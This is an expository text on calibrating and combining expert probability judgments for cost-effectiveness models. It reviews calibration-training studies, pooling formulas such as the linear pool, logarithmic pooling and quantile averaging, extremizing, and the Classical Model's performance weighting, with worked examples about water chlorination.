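Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions, with detailed feedback after each. The participants' calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the gain came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had much the same result. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

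In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave a 500-question test to 15 of the people they had trained three months to a year earlier, 12 untrained people and 8 calibration researchers, including themselves. Some of the trained people had seen the questions before, but not the answers. On average, the untrained group was overconfident by 5.7 percentage points, the trained group was underconfident by 2.9 points, and the researchers were underconfident by 6.8 points. The researchers knew that people tend to be overconfident and had apparently overcorrected.

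The trained group was the best calibrated, but it was no better than the untrained group at telling easy questions from hard ones. When the share of correct answers was 10 points higher on easy questions than on hard ones, average confidence was only about 3 points higher in the trained group, nearly 4 in the untrained group and 6 among the researchers. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggest that the trained group may have done well because the test happened to be about as hard as the questions in its training.

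Kelly and Mandel found a similar problem when they tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts on city populations before and after the Hubbard course. Judging by the averages in the paper, the analysts' 90% intervals contained the truth less than half the time before the course and roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the time afterwards. On true/false questions, the analysts were underconfident to begin with and became more so afterwards. Those who improved most on intervals did not tend to improve on true/false questions. The course seems to have taught analysts to be less confident in general. The study had no control group, and it can't show whether the change lasted because most analysts took the second test within a few days.

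Simpler forms of training may not work. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, argues that a score used for training needs to do more than reward honest answers. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, tested a score designed to be intuitive for learners. In two experiments with 610 and 871 people, some participants learned only whether each answer was correct, while others also saw their score and how over- or underconfident they had been. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration compared with a control group that received none.

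### Trials with forecasts of real events

The Good Judgment Project was a research team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. It randomly assigned volunteers to receive an hour of online training or none, and to work alone or in a team. The volunteers then forecast events such as whether the United Nations would recognise a Palestinian state by a given date.

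Moore and colleagues analysed nearly 500,000 forecasts from the first three years of the tournament. They measured overconfidence as the average probability that people gave to the outcome they thought most likely, minus the share of the time they were right. Among people who worked alone, overconfidence was 4.3 percentage points without training and 2.0 with training. Trained people were 1.4 points less confident and right 0.8 points more often, so most of the difference came from lower confidence. The benefit lasted the whole tournament year.

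*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared the Brier scores of trained and untrained people who worked alone. It used an older version of the score, which runs from 0 to 2, so someone who always answered 50% to yes/no questions would score 0.5.

| Year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
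| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Besides calibration, the training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates and to use statistical models. In the fourth year, trained forecasters reported which principles they had used, and their forecasts tended to be better when they had compared the event with similar ones. The improvement may therefore have come more from better reasoning about the questions than from practice in judging confidence.

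In another tournament, researchers randomly assigned people either to about 30 minutes of training or to reading popular articles about forecasting that gave no advice on how to be more accurate. According to *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), the trained group was more accurate by 0.56 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Because the control group also read about forecasting, the difference is less likely to have come from simply spending time on the subject.

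Chang and colleagues' results for newcomers after the first year are weaker than their overall results. Trained newcomers scored 10%, 3% and 7% better than untrained ones in years two, three and four, but none of these differences was statistically significant at the 5% level.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised with the correct answers, then with predictions from an AI classifier that was right 94% of the time, and then took a test without help. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw probabilities adjusted to match its accuracy, most of them close to 0% or 100%. A third saw only its yes/no predictions.

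Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, with miscalibration falling from about 0.06 to 0.04. Its resolution rose slightly, but not clearly more than in the other groups. These participants seem to have learned mainly to give fewer extreme answers, much like the intelligence analysts in Kelly and Mandel's study.

### Training, feedback, practice and selection

Training courses usually combine instruction with feedback, so it is hard to tell which of them helps. Feedback may give only the correct answers, or it may also compare a person's confidence with how often they were right. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and gave them different kinds of feedback. Calibration feedback improved their calibration and reduced their tendency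 to give probabilities that were too high. Martin and Mandel's negative results suggest that such feedback isn't always enough without instruction.

Practice alone seems to do little for calibration. Moore and colleagues found that people with three years in the tournament were about as well calibrated as those with one. Chang and colleagues found that people who made more forecasts per question were more accurate, but this may not be because of practice. People chose how often to update their forecasts, so those who updated more may have been more diligent, and their later forecasts could draw on more recent news.

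Selection can also be mistaken for learning. Chang and colleagues counted only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, and people chose whether to return for another year. If training made weaker forecasters more likely to drop out, the trained group's average would improve even if nobody learned anything.

An organisation can test people's calibration and keep those who do well. About a third of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants already used probabilities quite well before training. Martin and Mandel found that people who were more willing to consider evidence against their own views were better calibrated, but did not improve more during the experiment. Asking people how expert they are is a poor substitute for a test. In the Good Judgment Project, self-rated expertise was not strongly related to calibration or accuracy.

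### Does practice carry over to an expert's own field?

Experts can practise calibration on trivia questions, but a cost-effectiveness model needs their judgment about quantities such as ten-year survival. The forum post *Does calibrated probability assessment training work* objects that much of the evidence for practising on trivia comes from tests that also use trivia. Muehlhauser reports that Hubbard had trained over 1,000 people and that 80% reached perfect calibration, though this was also measured on trivia. He also cites reports that Shell's geologists became well calibrated at predicting where drilling would find oil. They had practised on old drilling sites from the company's files, so their success is evidence for practising on questions from the expert's own field.

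*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (2023) provides the best direct evidence that general calibration practice improves forecasts on other questions. In this exploratory study, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of the app's more challenging training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores. This evidence is weaker than a comparison of randomly assigned groups because the researchers compared matched students. The tournament trials also show improvement on real questions, but their training taught forecasting methods as well as calibration.

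However, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training had no effect on two tasks, and the intelligence analysts' progress on intervals didn't extend to true/false questions about the same subject. If training mainly makes people less confident, it will help only those who are overconfident about the target quantity. The students in the York experiment gave distributions that were too narrow when the evidence was weak and too wide when it was strong. Teaching them all to widen their intervals would have helped when the evidence was weak but done harm when it was strong.

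Analysts usually turn to elicitation when evidence is weak, so encouraging experts to give wider intervals will probably help more often than it hurts. But none of these trials tested doctors on long-term treatment effects or grantmakers on the value of research. Kelly and Mandel point to weather forecasters and experienced bridge players as people with excellent calibration, and both groups get prompt feedback on the kind of judgment they make every day. A specialist estimating ten-year survival with a new drug has to wait ten years for the answer. The closest substitute is to practise on older drugs whose long-term results are already known. The practice would need to include both easy and hard questions so that experts can see whether their intervals are too narrow, too wide or both.

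## Combining several experts by formula

Training may make experts better calibrated, but it won't make them agree. Experts A, B and C gave medians of 6%, 10% and 18% for the reduction in child deaths, but a cost-effectiveness model needs one distribution. The analyst can bring the experts together to agree on one (consensus aggregation) or combine their distributions with a formula. *Using experts’ beliefs to inform public policies in health* (Jankovic, 2018) reports that health modellers most often use a formula.

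### Three ways to combine distributions

In the formulas below, w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the experts' weights, which add up to 1. The examples give each expert a weight of one third, although an analyst could give more weight to those who do well on questions with known answers.

The linear pool is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. If F₁(x) is A's probability that the true reduction is x or less, and F₂(x) and F₃(x) are B's and C's, the pooled probability is

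F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + w₃F₃(x)

For example, A's curve gives a 71% chance that the reduction is below 7.5%, B's gives 28% and C's gives 4%, so the pool gives 34%. To sample from this pool, an analyst can pick an expert at random for each run of the probabilistic analysis and draw a value from that expert's distribution.

The logarithmic pool, or geometric pool, multiplies the heights of the experts' curves. If f₁(x) is the height of A's curve at x, the height of the pooled curve is

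f(x) = k × f₁(x)^w₁ × f₂(x)^w₂ × f₃(x)^w₃

The constant k makes the total probability 1. This pool gives more weight to values that all the experts find plausible. If one expert gives a range of values zero probability, the pool does too, whatever the others think.

Quantile averaging takes the average of the experts' values at each probability. If Q₁(p) is A's quantile for probability p, then

Q(p) = w₁Q₁(p) + w₂Q₂(p) + w₃Q₃(p)

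The pooled 5% quantile is the average of 2%, 4% and 8%, which is 4.7%. An analyst who has three quantiles from each expert can average them across experts without fitting curves, whereas the other two formulas need each expert's whole distribution.

The table shows all three pools, calculated from beta curves that match each expert's 5% and 95% quantiles. A's curve has α = 3.59 and β = 54.7, B's is the one from earlier, and C's has α = 4.44 and β = 17.8. The means are 6.2% for A, 10.8% for B and 19.9% for C.

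| Pool | Mean | Median | 90% interval | Chance that the reduction is below 7.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 12.3% | 10.2% | 2.9% to 28.8% | 34% |
| Logarithmic | 10.2% | 9.6% | 3.7% to 19.1% | 32% |
| Quantile averaging | 12.3% | 11.6% | 4.7% to 22.3% | 20% |

(The last median is slightly above the average of the stated medians, 11.3%, because the beta curves don't pass exactly through them.)

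The funder in the example needs a reduction of at least 7.5%. With the same expert answers, the chance of falling short is about one in three under the linear or logarithmic pool and one in five under quantile averaging. The logarithmic pool's mean is also 17% lower than the other two, so the funder would expect to prevent fewer deaths. It is lower because A's curve is the narrowest and gives almost no probability to the high values that C expects.

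### Why the linear pool is wider

The linear pool and quantile averaging always have the same mean if the weights are the same. In the linear pool, a random draw comes from expert A with probability w₁, and draws from A average μ₁, the mean of A's distribution. The pooled mean is therefore

μ = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + w₃μ₃

Under quantile averaging, the mean of the pooled distribution is the weighted average of the experts' means. This is because the mean of any distribution is the average of its quantiles over all probabilities from 0 to 1, and each pooled quantile is the same weighted average of the experts' quantiles.

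The two pools differ in spread. The variance of a distribution is the average of the squared values minus the square of the mean. For an expert with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², the average squared value is σᵢ² + μᵢ². Adding up over the experts gives the variance of the linear pool:

variance = Σwᵢ(σᵢ² + μᵢ²) − μ² = Σwᵢσᵢ² + Σwᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The first term on the right is the average variance within the experts' distributions, and the second is the variance between their means. In the example, they are about 34 and 33 squared percentage points. Their total of 67 corresponds to a standard deviation of 8.2 percentage points. Almost half of the total variance comes from disagreement between the experts.

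*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) proves that, with equal weights, the quantile average never has a larger variance than the first term alone. Here its variance is about 30, which is a standard deviation of 5.5 points. The distance between the experts' estimates doesn't affect its spread. If C's whole curve moved up by 20 points, the linear pool would become much wider, but the quantile average would stay the same width.

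If a model's benefit is proportional to the target quantity, both pools give the same expected benefit. The choice of pool still affects the estimated chance that the programme will fall short and the estimated value of a further trial.

### The dispute over quantile averaging

*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that a linear pool of well-calibrated experts is underconfident. Each expert's distribution is already wide enough for that expert's own errors. When the analyst averages the experts, errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the pooled mean should be closer to the truth than a typical expert's mean. That would justify a distribution narrower than a typical expert's, but the linear pool gives a wider one.

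Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (*Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?*, 2013) propose quantile averaging as an alternative to the linear pool. In their tests on economic growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, quantile averaging beat the linear pool both when the pool was underconfident and when it was overconfident.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call quantile averaging a "rather severe mistake". In their example, one expert's 90% interval is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Quantile averaging gives an interval from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's and lies entirely in a region that both consider unlikely. The linear pool spreads its probability from 0 to 11.

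Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report the statistical accuracy of individual and combined estimates from 33 professional studies. In each study, a panel of 4 to 21 experts answered 7 to 17 questions from their field whose true answers later became known. Statistical accuracy is the p-value of the hypothesis that the stated probabilities are correct. A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a mismatch between those probabilities and the true answers. The quantile average had a p-value below 5% in 18 of the 33 studies and below 0.1% in 9. The best single expert in each study had a p-value below 5% in 7 studies and never below 0.1%.

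Cooke later extended the comparison to 49 studies. The quantile average had a p-value below 5% in 28 of them and below 0.1% in 15, while the equally weighted linear pool had a p-value below 5% in 2 and below 0.1% in 1. In one study the p-value was 0.88 for the linear pool and less than a billionth for the quantile average. Cooke found nothing about that panel that would have predicted the failure beforehand.

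These results partly reflect who was on the panels. Only 140 of the 530 experts in the 49 studies had a p-value above 5%. Most of the others were probably overconfident, and a linear pool compensates for overconfidence by adding the variance between the experts' means. The tests are strong evidence against quantile averaging for panels like these, but they don't contradict the theory about well-calibrated experts. Quantile averaging scored about twice as high as the linear pool on informativeness, a measure of how concentrated a distribution is, and had the higher p-value in 11 of the 49 studies.

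Evidence from other fields is mixed. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, cite two studies of electricity prices in which the linear pool was more accurate and one in which quantile averaging was. For wave heights, the two were about equal. Taylor and Meng suggest choosing by past performance:

- If both pools have been too wide, use quantile averaging.
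- If both have been too narrow, use the linear pool.
- If the quantile average has been too narrow and the linear pool too wide, use a method between the two. Theirs averages the experts' cumulative curves along slanted lines, whereas the linear pool averages them vertically and quantile averaging horizontally.

Most elicitations for cost-effectiveness models have no such record. When nobody can check the predictions in time, Howerton, Runge and colleagues advise choosing a formula based on why the predictions differ (*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, 2023). They recommend the linear pool when the predictions come from rival accounts of how the world works, since one of them may be right, and quantile averaging when the differences are random errors around a shared view.

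Four simulated models of an epidemic among 1,000 people illustrate how quantile averaging and the linear pool differ. Two models assumed that immunity fades and two that it lasts. With lasting immunity, the models mostly predicted 500 to 1,000 cases over a year, while with fading immunity a second possibility was 1,500 to 2,000. The quantile average put its second peak between 1,000 and 1,500, where neither assumption predicted one, and the linear pool scored better on 84% of the simulated outcomes. Fading immunity hardly affected the largest number of cases in a week, and the models differed mainly in how fast the disease spread. On this measure, quantile averaging scored better on 71% of outcomes when the true rate of spread was the average of the models' rates.

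For the chlorination example, the linear pool is the safer default. The experts probably get little feedback on mortality effects, so they are likely to be overconfident, and nobody can check their past forecasts of the same quantity. Quantile averaging would be reasonable if the experts had a good record on similar questions and their estimates differed only by small, apparently random amounts.

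### Medians and best guesses

The linear pool also tends to give better medians. In the 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found that the average of the experts' medians was typically 46% further from the truth than the linear pool's median. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, while the linear pool's median was close to 200. A few very high answers can pull up an average but have less effect on the middle of a pooled distribution. This advantage doesn't extend to the mean, which many models use, because both pools have the same mean.

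Another way to limit the influence of extreme experts is to take the median of their cumulative probabilities at each value of x. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that the median is better calibrated than the linear pool when the experts are independent and well calibrated. For A, B and C, the median would be B's distribution however far away A and C are, because B's cumulative probability always lies between the other two.

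Wide intervals alone are a poor basis for a best guess. In *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, Song, Wang and Kong (2026) studied quantities with known limits, such as a percentage between 0 and 100. They assumed that each additional expert adds less information than the last, but that the analyst doesn't know how the experts' information overlaps. With three experts and 58% intervals or wider, no formula that uses only the intervals has a better worst case than always guessing the middle of the possible range. If the experts give medians, the analyst can improve on that worst case by averaging them and moving that average towards the middle of the range. Real panels may do much better than the worst case, but this finding is a reason to ask for medians as well as 90% intervals.

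### Combining single probabilities

Sometimes experts estimate the probability of a single event, such as a grant leading to a successful trial. In the chlorination example, the event could be that the programme reduces deaths by more than 7.5%. A's curve implies a probability of 29%, B's 72% and C's 96%.

The mean of the three estimates is 66% and the median is 72%. A third option is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A's odds are therefore 0.29 ÷ 0.71, or 0.41, B's are 2.6 and C's are 24. The cube root of their product is about 2.9, which corresponds to a probability of 75%.

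For a yes/no event, the geometric mean of the experts' odds gives the same result as a logarithmic pool, provided the analyst rescales the pooled probabilities to add up to 1. Colson and Cooke use the plain geometric mean of 0.01 and 0.99, which is 0.0995, to show how strongly geometric averaging favours small numbers. But the probabilities that the event does not happen are 0.99 and 0.01, so their geometric mean is also 0.0995. Rescaling gives a pooled probability of 0.0995 ÷ (0.0995 + 0.0995), or 0.5. The odds are 1/99 and 99, and their geometric mean is 1, which also corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

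With geometric pooling, the order of the steps matters. Combining the three experts' whole curves first gives a 68% chance that the reduction exceeds 7.5%, while pooling their individual probabilities of that event gives 75%. Linear pooling gives 66% either way.

The mean forecast's Brier score is also never worse than the experts' average Brier score, because the experts' average equals the mean forecast's score plus the variance of their forecasts. If the reduction exceeds 7.5%, the experts' average score is 0.195 and the mean forecast scores 0.118. The difference of 0.077 is the variance of the three probabilities. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a paper on forecasting with AI, points out that this proof doesn't apply to averaging log odds, although that method did well on one of its question sets.

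The choice of formula matters most for unlikely events. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses the example of two experts who give an event a 1% and a 10% chance. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives 5.5%. The post argues for the arithmetic mean if you don't know which expert to trust. For a research grant whose value depends on an unlikely breakthrough, using 5.5% instead of 3.2% would raise the estimated value by about 70%.

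On typical questions, the differences between formulas are often small. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) compared many formulas in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* and found that most performed about equally well, though most beat the simple mean and the median.

### Extremizing

All of these averages stay within the range of the experts' answers, but sometimes the best estimate lies outside it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of two experts who forecast whether a coin will land heads tomorrow. The coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0% to 100%, with every value equally likely. Each expert has seen one flip land heads, which justifies a forecast of 2/3. The right pooled forecast is also 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but it rises to 3/4 if they saw different flips, because together they have then seen two heads.

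Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the pooled probability further from 50%. A common method raises the pooled odds to a power d greater than 1. In the coin example, the pooled odds are 2 and the right odds are 3, so d should be about 1.6. With d = 1.5, the 75% from experts A, B and C would become 83%.

The right amount of extremizing depends on how much information the experts share. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that forecasts from close collaborators need little extremizing, while those from very different sources need a lot. Even different sources can share an error, which extremizing would make worse. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) found that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters (forecasters with an exceptional record) often needed little or no extremizing.

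Health experts have often read the same trials, especially if the analyst has given them all the same summary. If their answers all rest on those trials, extremizing would count the same evidence several times.

Extremizing away from 50% can also move a pooled forecast in the wrong direction. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, use the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days, so a forecast of 40% is more extreme than one of 30%. Suppose two forecasters start from 10% and each reaches 30% using independent evidence. Their combined evidence supports a pooled forecast above 30%, but extremizing away from 50% would put it below 30%.

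The exact odds are the product of the forecasters' odds divided by the starting odds, so that the starting odds count only once. This gives 0.43 × 0.43 ÷ 0.11, or about 1.65, a probability of 62%. It assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent both on rainy days and on dry days. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that if the forecasters share enough information, the right forecast can be closer to the usual rate than their average is.

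*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves, for one model of how forecasters' information overlaps, that a small amount of extremizing is more likely to help than to harm. This doesn't show that a large amount will help. An analyst needs past forecasts from similar experts to choose how much to extremize, and few elicitations for cost-effectiveness models have them.

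### What the disagreement is about

The same three answers can call for different formulas, depending on why they differ. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show this for two probabilities, 0.3 and 0.8:

| What the two probabilities represent | Right formula | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two alternative cases, equally likely to apply | Mean | 0.55 |
| The same evidence, reported with different distortions that cancel out | Geometric mean of the odds | 0.57 |
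| Independent evidence about one event, from a starting probability of 50% | Product of the odds | 0.63 |

When experts give distributions, the analyst also has to find out whether they are describing the same thing. Suppose A, B and C are all describing the same district but disagree about whether chlorine kills the germs that cause most child deaths there. Only one reduction in deaths is the true one, so at most one of their accounts is right. The linear pool gives some probability to each account.

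Now suppose each expert is describing the district where they have worked. C might work where the water is dirtiest and A where many families already boil theirs. All three could be right, so their different medians show variation between places rather than uncertainty about a single fact. Jankovic notes that training for elicitation often covers this distinction, because experts may report how much patients vary when the analyst wants the experts' uncertainty about the average.

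If the programme will cover all three districts, and the same number of children would die in each without it, the overall reduction is the average of the three districts' reductions. Its mean is still 12.3%, but its standard deviation depends on how the experts' errors are related. If the errors are independent, it is 3.4 percentage points. If all three experts are too optimistic or too pessimistic to the same degree, it is 5.5 points. In that second case, the distribution of the overall reduction is the quantile average, which Cooke shows is the distribution of an average of quantities that rise and fall together. The linear pool's standard deviation of 8.2 points would greatly overstate the uncertainty about the overall reduction.

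The linear pool is right again if the programme will go to only one of the districts and nobody knows which. Once the funder knows the district, it should use only the estimate from that district's expert. It may then find that the programme is worth funding in C's district but not in A's.

Quantile averaging also works for estimating a distribution between two points that experts have judged. In Cooke's example, experts have judged how widely an air pollution plume spreads 10 and 20 kilometres downwind, and the analyst needs a distribution for 15 kilometres. A linear pool of the two distributions could be more uncertain than an expert was at 20 kilometres, which makes no sense for a point in between. The same problem could arise for a health modeller who has distributions for a drug's effect after five and ten years and needs one for year seven.

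The analyst can't tell from the experts' numbers alone which of these situations applies, and has to ask which children each expert had in mind and what evidence they relied on. If the experts understood the question differently, asking again about a named population is better than looking for a formula that fits the answers.

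## Weighting experts by their answers to questions with known answers

The pools calculated so far gave experts A, B and C equal weight. An analyst who knew that one of them judged such quantities much better would want to give that expert more weight. Few experts have a record that would show this, but an analyst can create one by asking calibration questions, which are questions from the experts' own field whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn.

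The best-known way to turn the answers into weights is the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s. According to Cooke and colleagues, analysts have used it to study nuclear safety, foodborne disease, ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

### Scoring statistical accuracy

In the Classical Model, experts usually give their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every calibration question and target quantity. The three values divide the possible answers into four ranges, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If an expert's probabilities are right, about 5 in 100 true values will fall in the lowest range, 45 in each of the middle two and 5 in the highest.

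The statistical accuracy score measures how well the true values fit this pattern. For N questions, the analyst calculates

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ ÷ pₖ)

where sₖ is the share of true values that fell in range k and pₖ is the probability the expert gave that range. A range with no true values in it adds nothing. T is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they move apart. Statistical accuracy is the chance of a T at least this large if the expert's probabilities are right. The analyst gets it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for tests of this kind.

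Suppose A, B and C answer ten calibration questions. For B, the numbers of true values in the four ranges are 1, 4, 4 and 1, so

T = 20 × [2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.45)] ≈ 0.89

and B's statistical accuracy is 0.83. No expert can score higher with ten questions, because a perfect match would need half a true value in each outer range. A's numbers are 3, 2, 2 and 3, which means that six of the ten true values missed A's 90% intervals. T is then about 15, and A's statistical accuracy is 0.0018.

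An expert can also score badly when every true value falls inside their intervals. If all ten true values fell between the median and the 95% quantile, the score would be about 0.001, because the medians were too low every time. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, gives this kind of error as a reason not to score forecasts individually and add up the results, as the Brier score does. Someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads gets the same Brier score whether 100 tosses produce 50 heads or 100.

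Experts who give similar answers can get very different scores for statistical accuracy. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe two experts who gave identical 90% intervals for ten questions. The first scored 0.83. The second differed only in four medians, which were exactly right, but scored 0.39. The method counts a true value equal to the median as falling in the range below it, so the second expert had 1, 6, 2 and 1 true values in the four ranges formed by the median and the ends of the interval. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences between scores above about 0.05. But the weights depend on the exact scores, so an expert with 0.39 gets less than half the weight of an equally informative expert with 0.83.

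### Scoring information

An expert could achieve good statistical accuracy by giving very wide intervals, so the Classical Model also rewards distributions that are more concentrated. The information score for one question is

information = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ ÷ rₖ)

where rₖ is the width of range k as a share of the full span of values. The span runs from the lowest value that any expert gave to the highest, plus a margin of 10% of that distance at each end. For a calibration question, it also has to include the true value. An expert who spreads the probability evenly over the whole span scores zero.

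The values for the reduction in child deaths run from A's 2% to C's 35%. With the margins, the range is −1.3% to 38.3%, where a negative reduction means more deaths. The information scores are 1.01 for A, 0.59 for B and 0.18 for C. Cooke's rule of thumb is that doubling the score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% interval.

Anyone can get a high information score by placing the three quantiles close together. Multiplying the information score by the statistical accuracy score limits the incentive to do this because, as Cooke notes, information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of less than three, while statistical accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

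### Weights, cutoff and pooled distribution

An expert's weight is proportional to

statistical accuracy × information

unless the statistical accuracy is below a cutoff, in which case the weight is zero. The table uses a cutoff of 0.05.

| Expert | True values in the four ranges | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 1.01 | 0.002 | 0% |
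| B | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 90% |
| C | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 10% |

Item weights use each expert's information score for the target quantity itself, so an expert who is less sure about a quantity gets less weight on it. Global weights use the expert's average information score over the calibration questions and are the same for every target quantity.

The analyst then combines the experts' distributions in a linear pool. The Classical Model spreads each expert's probability evenly within each of the four ranges, rather than fitting a beta or normal curve to the expert's answers. With equal weights, the pool for the reduction in deaths has a mean of 12.8% and a 90% interval from 2.4% to 32.3%. With the weights in the table, the mean is 12.3% and the interval runs from 4.0% to 27.9%. The chance that the reduction is below the 7.5% the funder requires falls from 32%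 to 29%. In this example, performance weighting narrows the distribution more than it shifts the centre.

Analysts usually let software choose the cutoff. The program tries each expert's statistical accuracy as the cutoff, scores the resulting pool as if it were another expert, and keeps the cutoff that gives the highest product of the two scores on the calibration questions. This "optimised" form of the method often leaves only one or two experts with any weight. The cutoff also has a theoretical purpose, which is to help ensure that experts get their best long-run expected score by stating what they believe.

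Experts may object if they spend a day on an elicitation and then receive a weight of zero. Hanea and Nane reply that these experts still help set the range of possible values, and that their knowledge often overlaps with that of experts with nonzero weights.

### Finding suitable questions

The quality of the weights depends on the questions used to calculate them. Hanea and Nane prefer questions that ask experts to predict something in their own field that the analyst can soon check. In their example, a panel meets in November 2019 to estimate the share of European children who will be unvaccinated in 2030. The calibration questions ask about the share in 2015 to 2018, which the World Health Organization will publish that December. If no such report is due, the analyst can use past data from the experts' field that they haven't seen (such as confidential records of salmonella outbreaks)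 or predictions from a neighbouring field. Past data from a neighbouring field are the last resort.

General-knowledge questions are a poor substitute for questions about the experts' own subject. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which Cooke and Goossens compared teachers at a technical training institution with their students. The teachers scored better on technical questions, but the two groups did about equally well on general knowledge.

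Health modellers may struggle to find good questions. For a new cancer drug, an analyst could ask about ten-year survival with older drugs, but specialists may remember the published results. Unpublished hospital records avoid this problem but may cover only the first year or two. For water chlorination, any specialist is likely to know the five pooled trials. The analyst could instead ask about diarrhoea rates in an unpublished survey, but someone who estimates diarrhoea rates well may not be good at estimating how much a programme reduces deaths.

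Experts who do well on one task don't always do well on another, even in the same field. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging the dependence between quantities. Hanea and Nane therefore want calibration questions to have exactly the same format as the questions about the target quantities.

The questions also take time. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten, and Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 target quantities. Fifteen extra questions would have made the short interviews in the prostate cancer study much longer. The analyst needs people who know the field to help write the questions, and those people can't then serve on the panel. The analyst must also leave the answers out of any evidence summary given to the experts.

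### What the developers' tests found

Most experts score poorly on statistical accuracy. In studies from before 2006, 73% of 322 experts scored below 0.05, according to Hanea and Nane, and the share was about the same in the 49 later studies discussed in the previous section. Linear pools do much better. Hanea and Nane examined three pools from each of 74 studies, one with equal weights and two with performance weights, and only 6.7% of the 222 pools scored below 0.05.

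Colson and Cooke compared performance weighting with equal weighting in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weighting had the higher product of statistical accuracy and information in 32 of them. But they scored the combined estimates on the same questions that had set the weights, which gives performance weighting an unfair advantage. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this objection to earlier tests by Cooke and Goossens, and adds that those tests used the same scoring formula that had set the weights.

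Cross-validation deals with the first problem by using some questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to test the pool. Colson and Cooke used 80% of the questions to set the weights. In a study with ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose those eight. For each choice, a program calculates the weights from the eight questions and scores both pools on the other two. It then averages the scores for each pool over all 45 choices.

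Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues extended the test to the 49 studies, which had 580 calibration questions in all, and performance weighting did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of it doing better in 42 or more would be less than one in five million. The combined score for performance weighting was typically 1.6 times that for equal weighting.

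Performance weighting scored better than equal weighting because its distributions were more concentrated. On the questions left out, its mean statistical accuracy was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. A perfectly accurate expert would average about 0.5, so neither figure is bad. In the 33 studies, the performance-weighted distributions had about twice the information score of the equally weighted ones, which corresponds to 90% intervals roughly half as wide.

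Two questions are too few to show reliably that a pool is overconfident. If one true value falls outside the pool's 90% interval and the other falls inside, the pool still scores 0.19. Colson and Cooke point out that having so few questions affects both methods equally. However, it makes differences in accuracy harder to detect while leaving differences in information intact, which favours the narrower pool.

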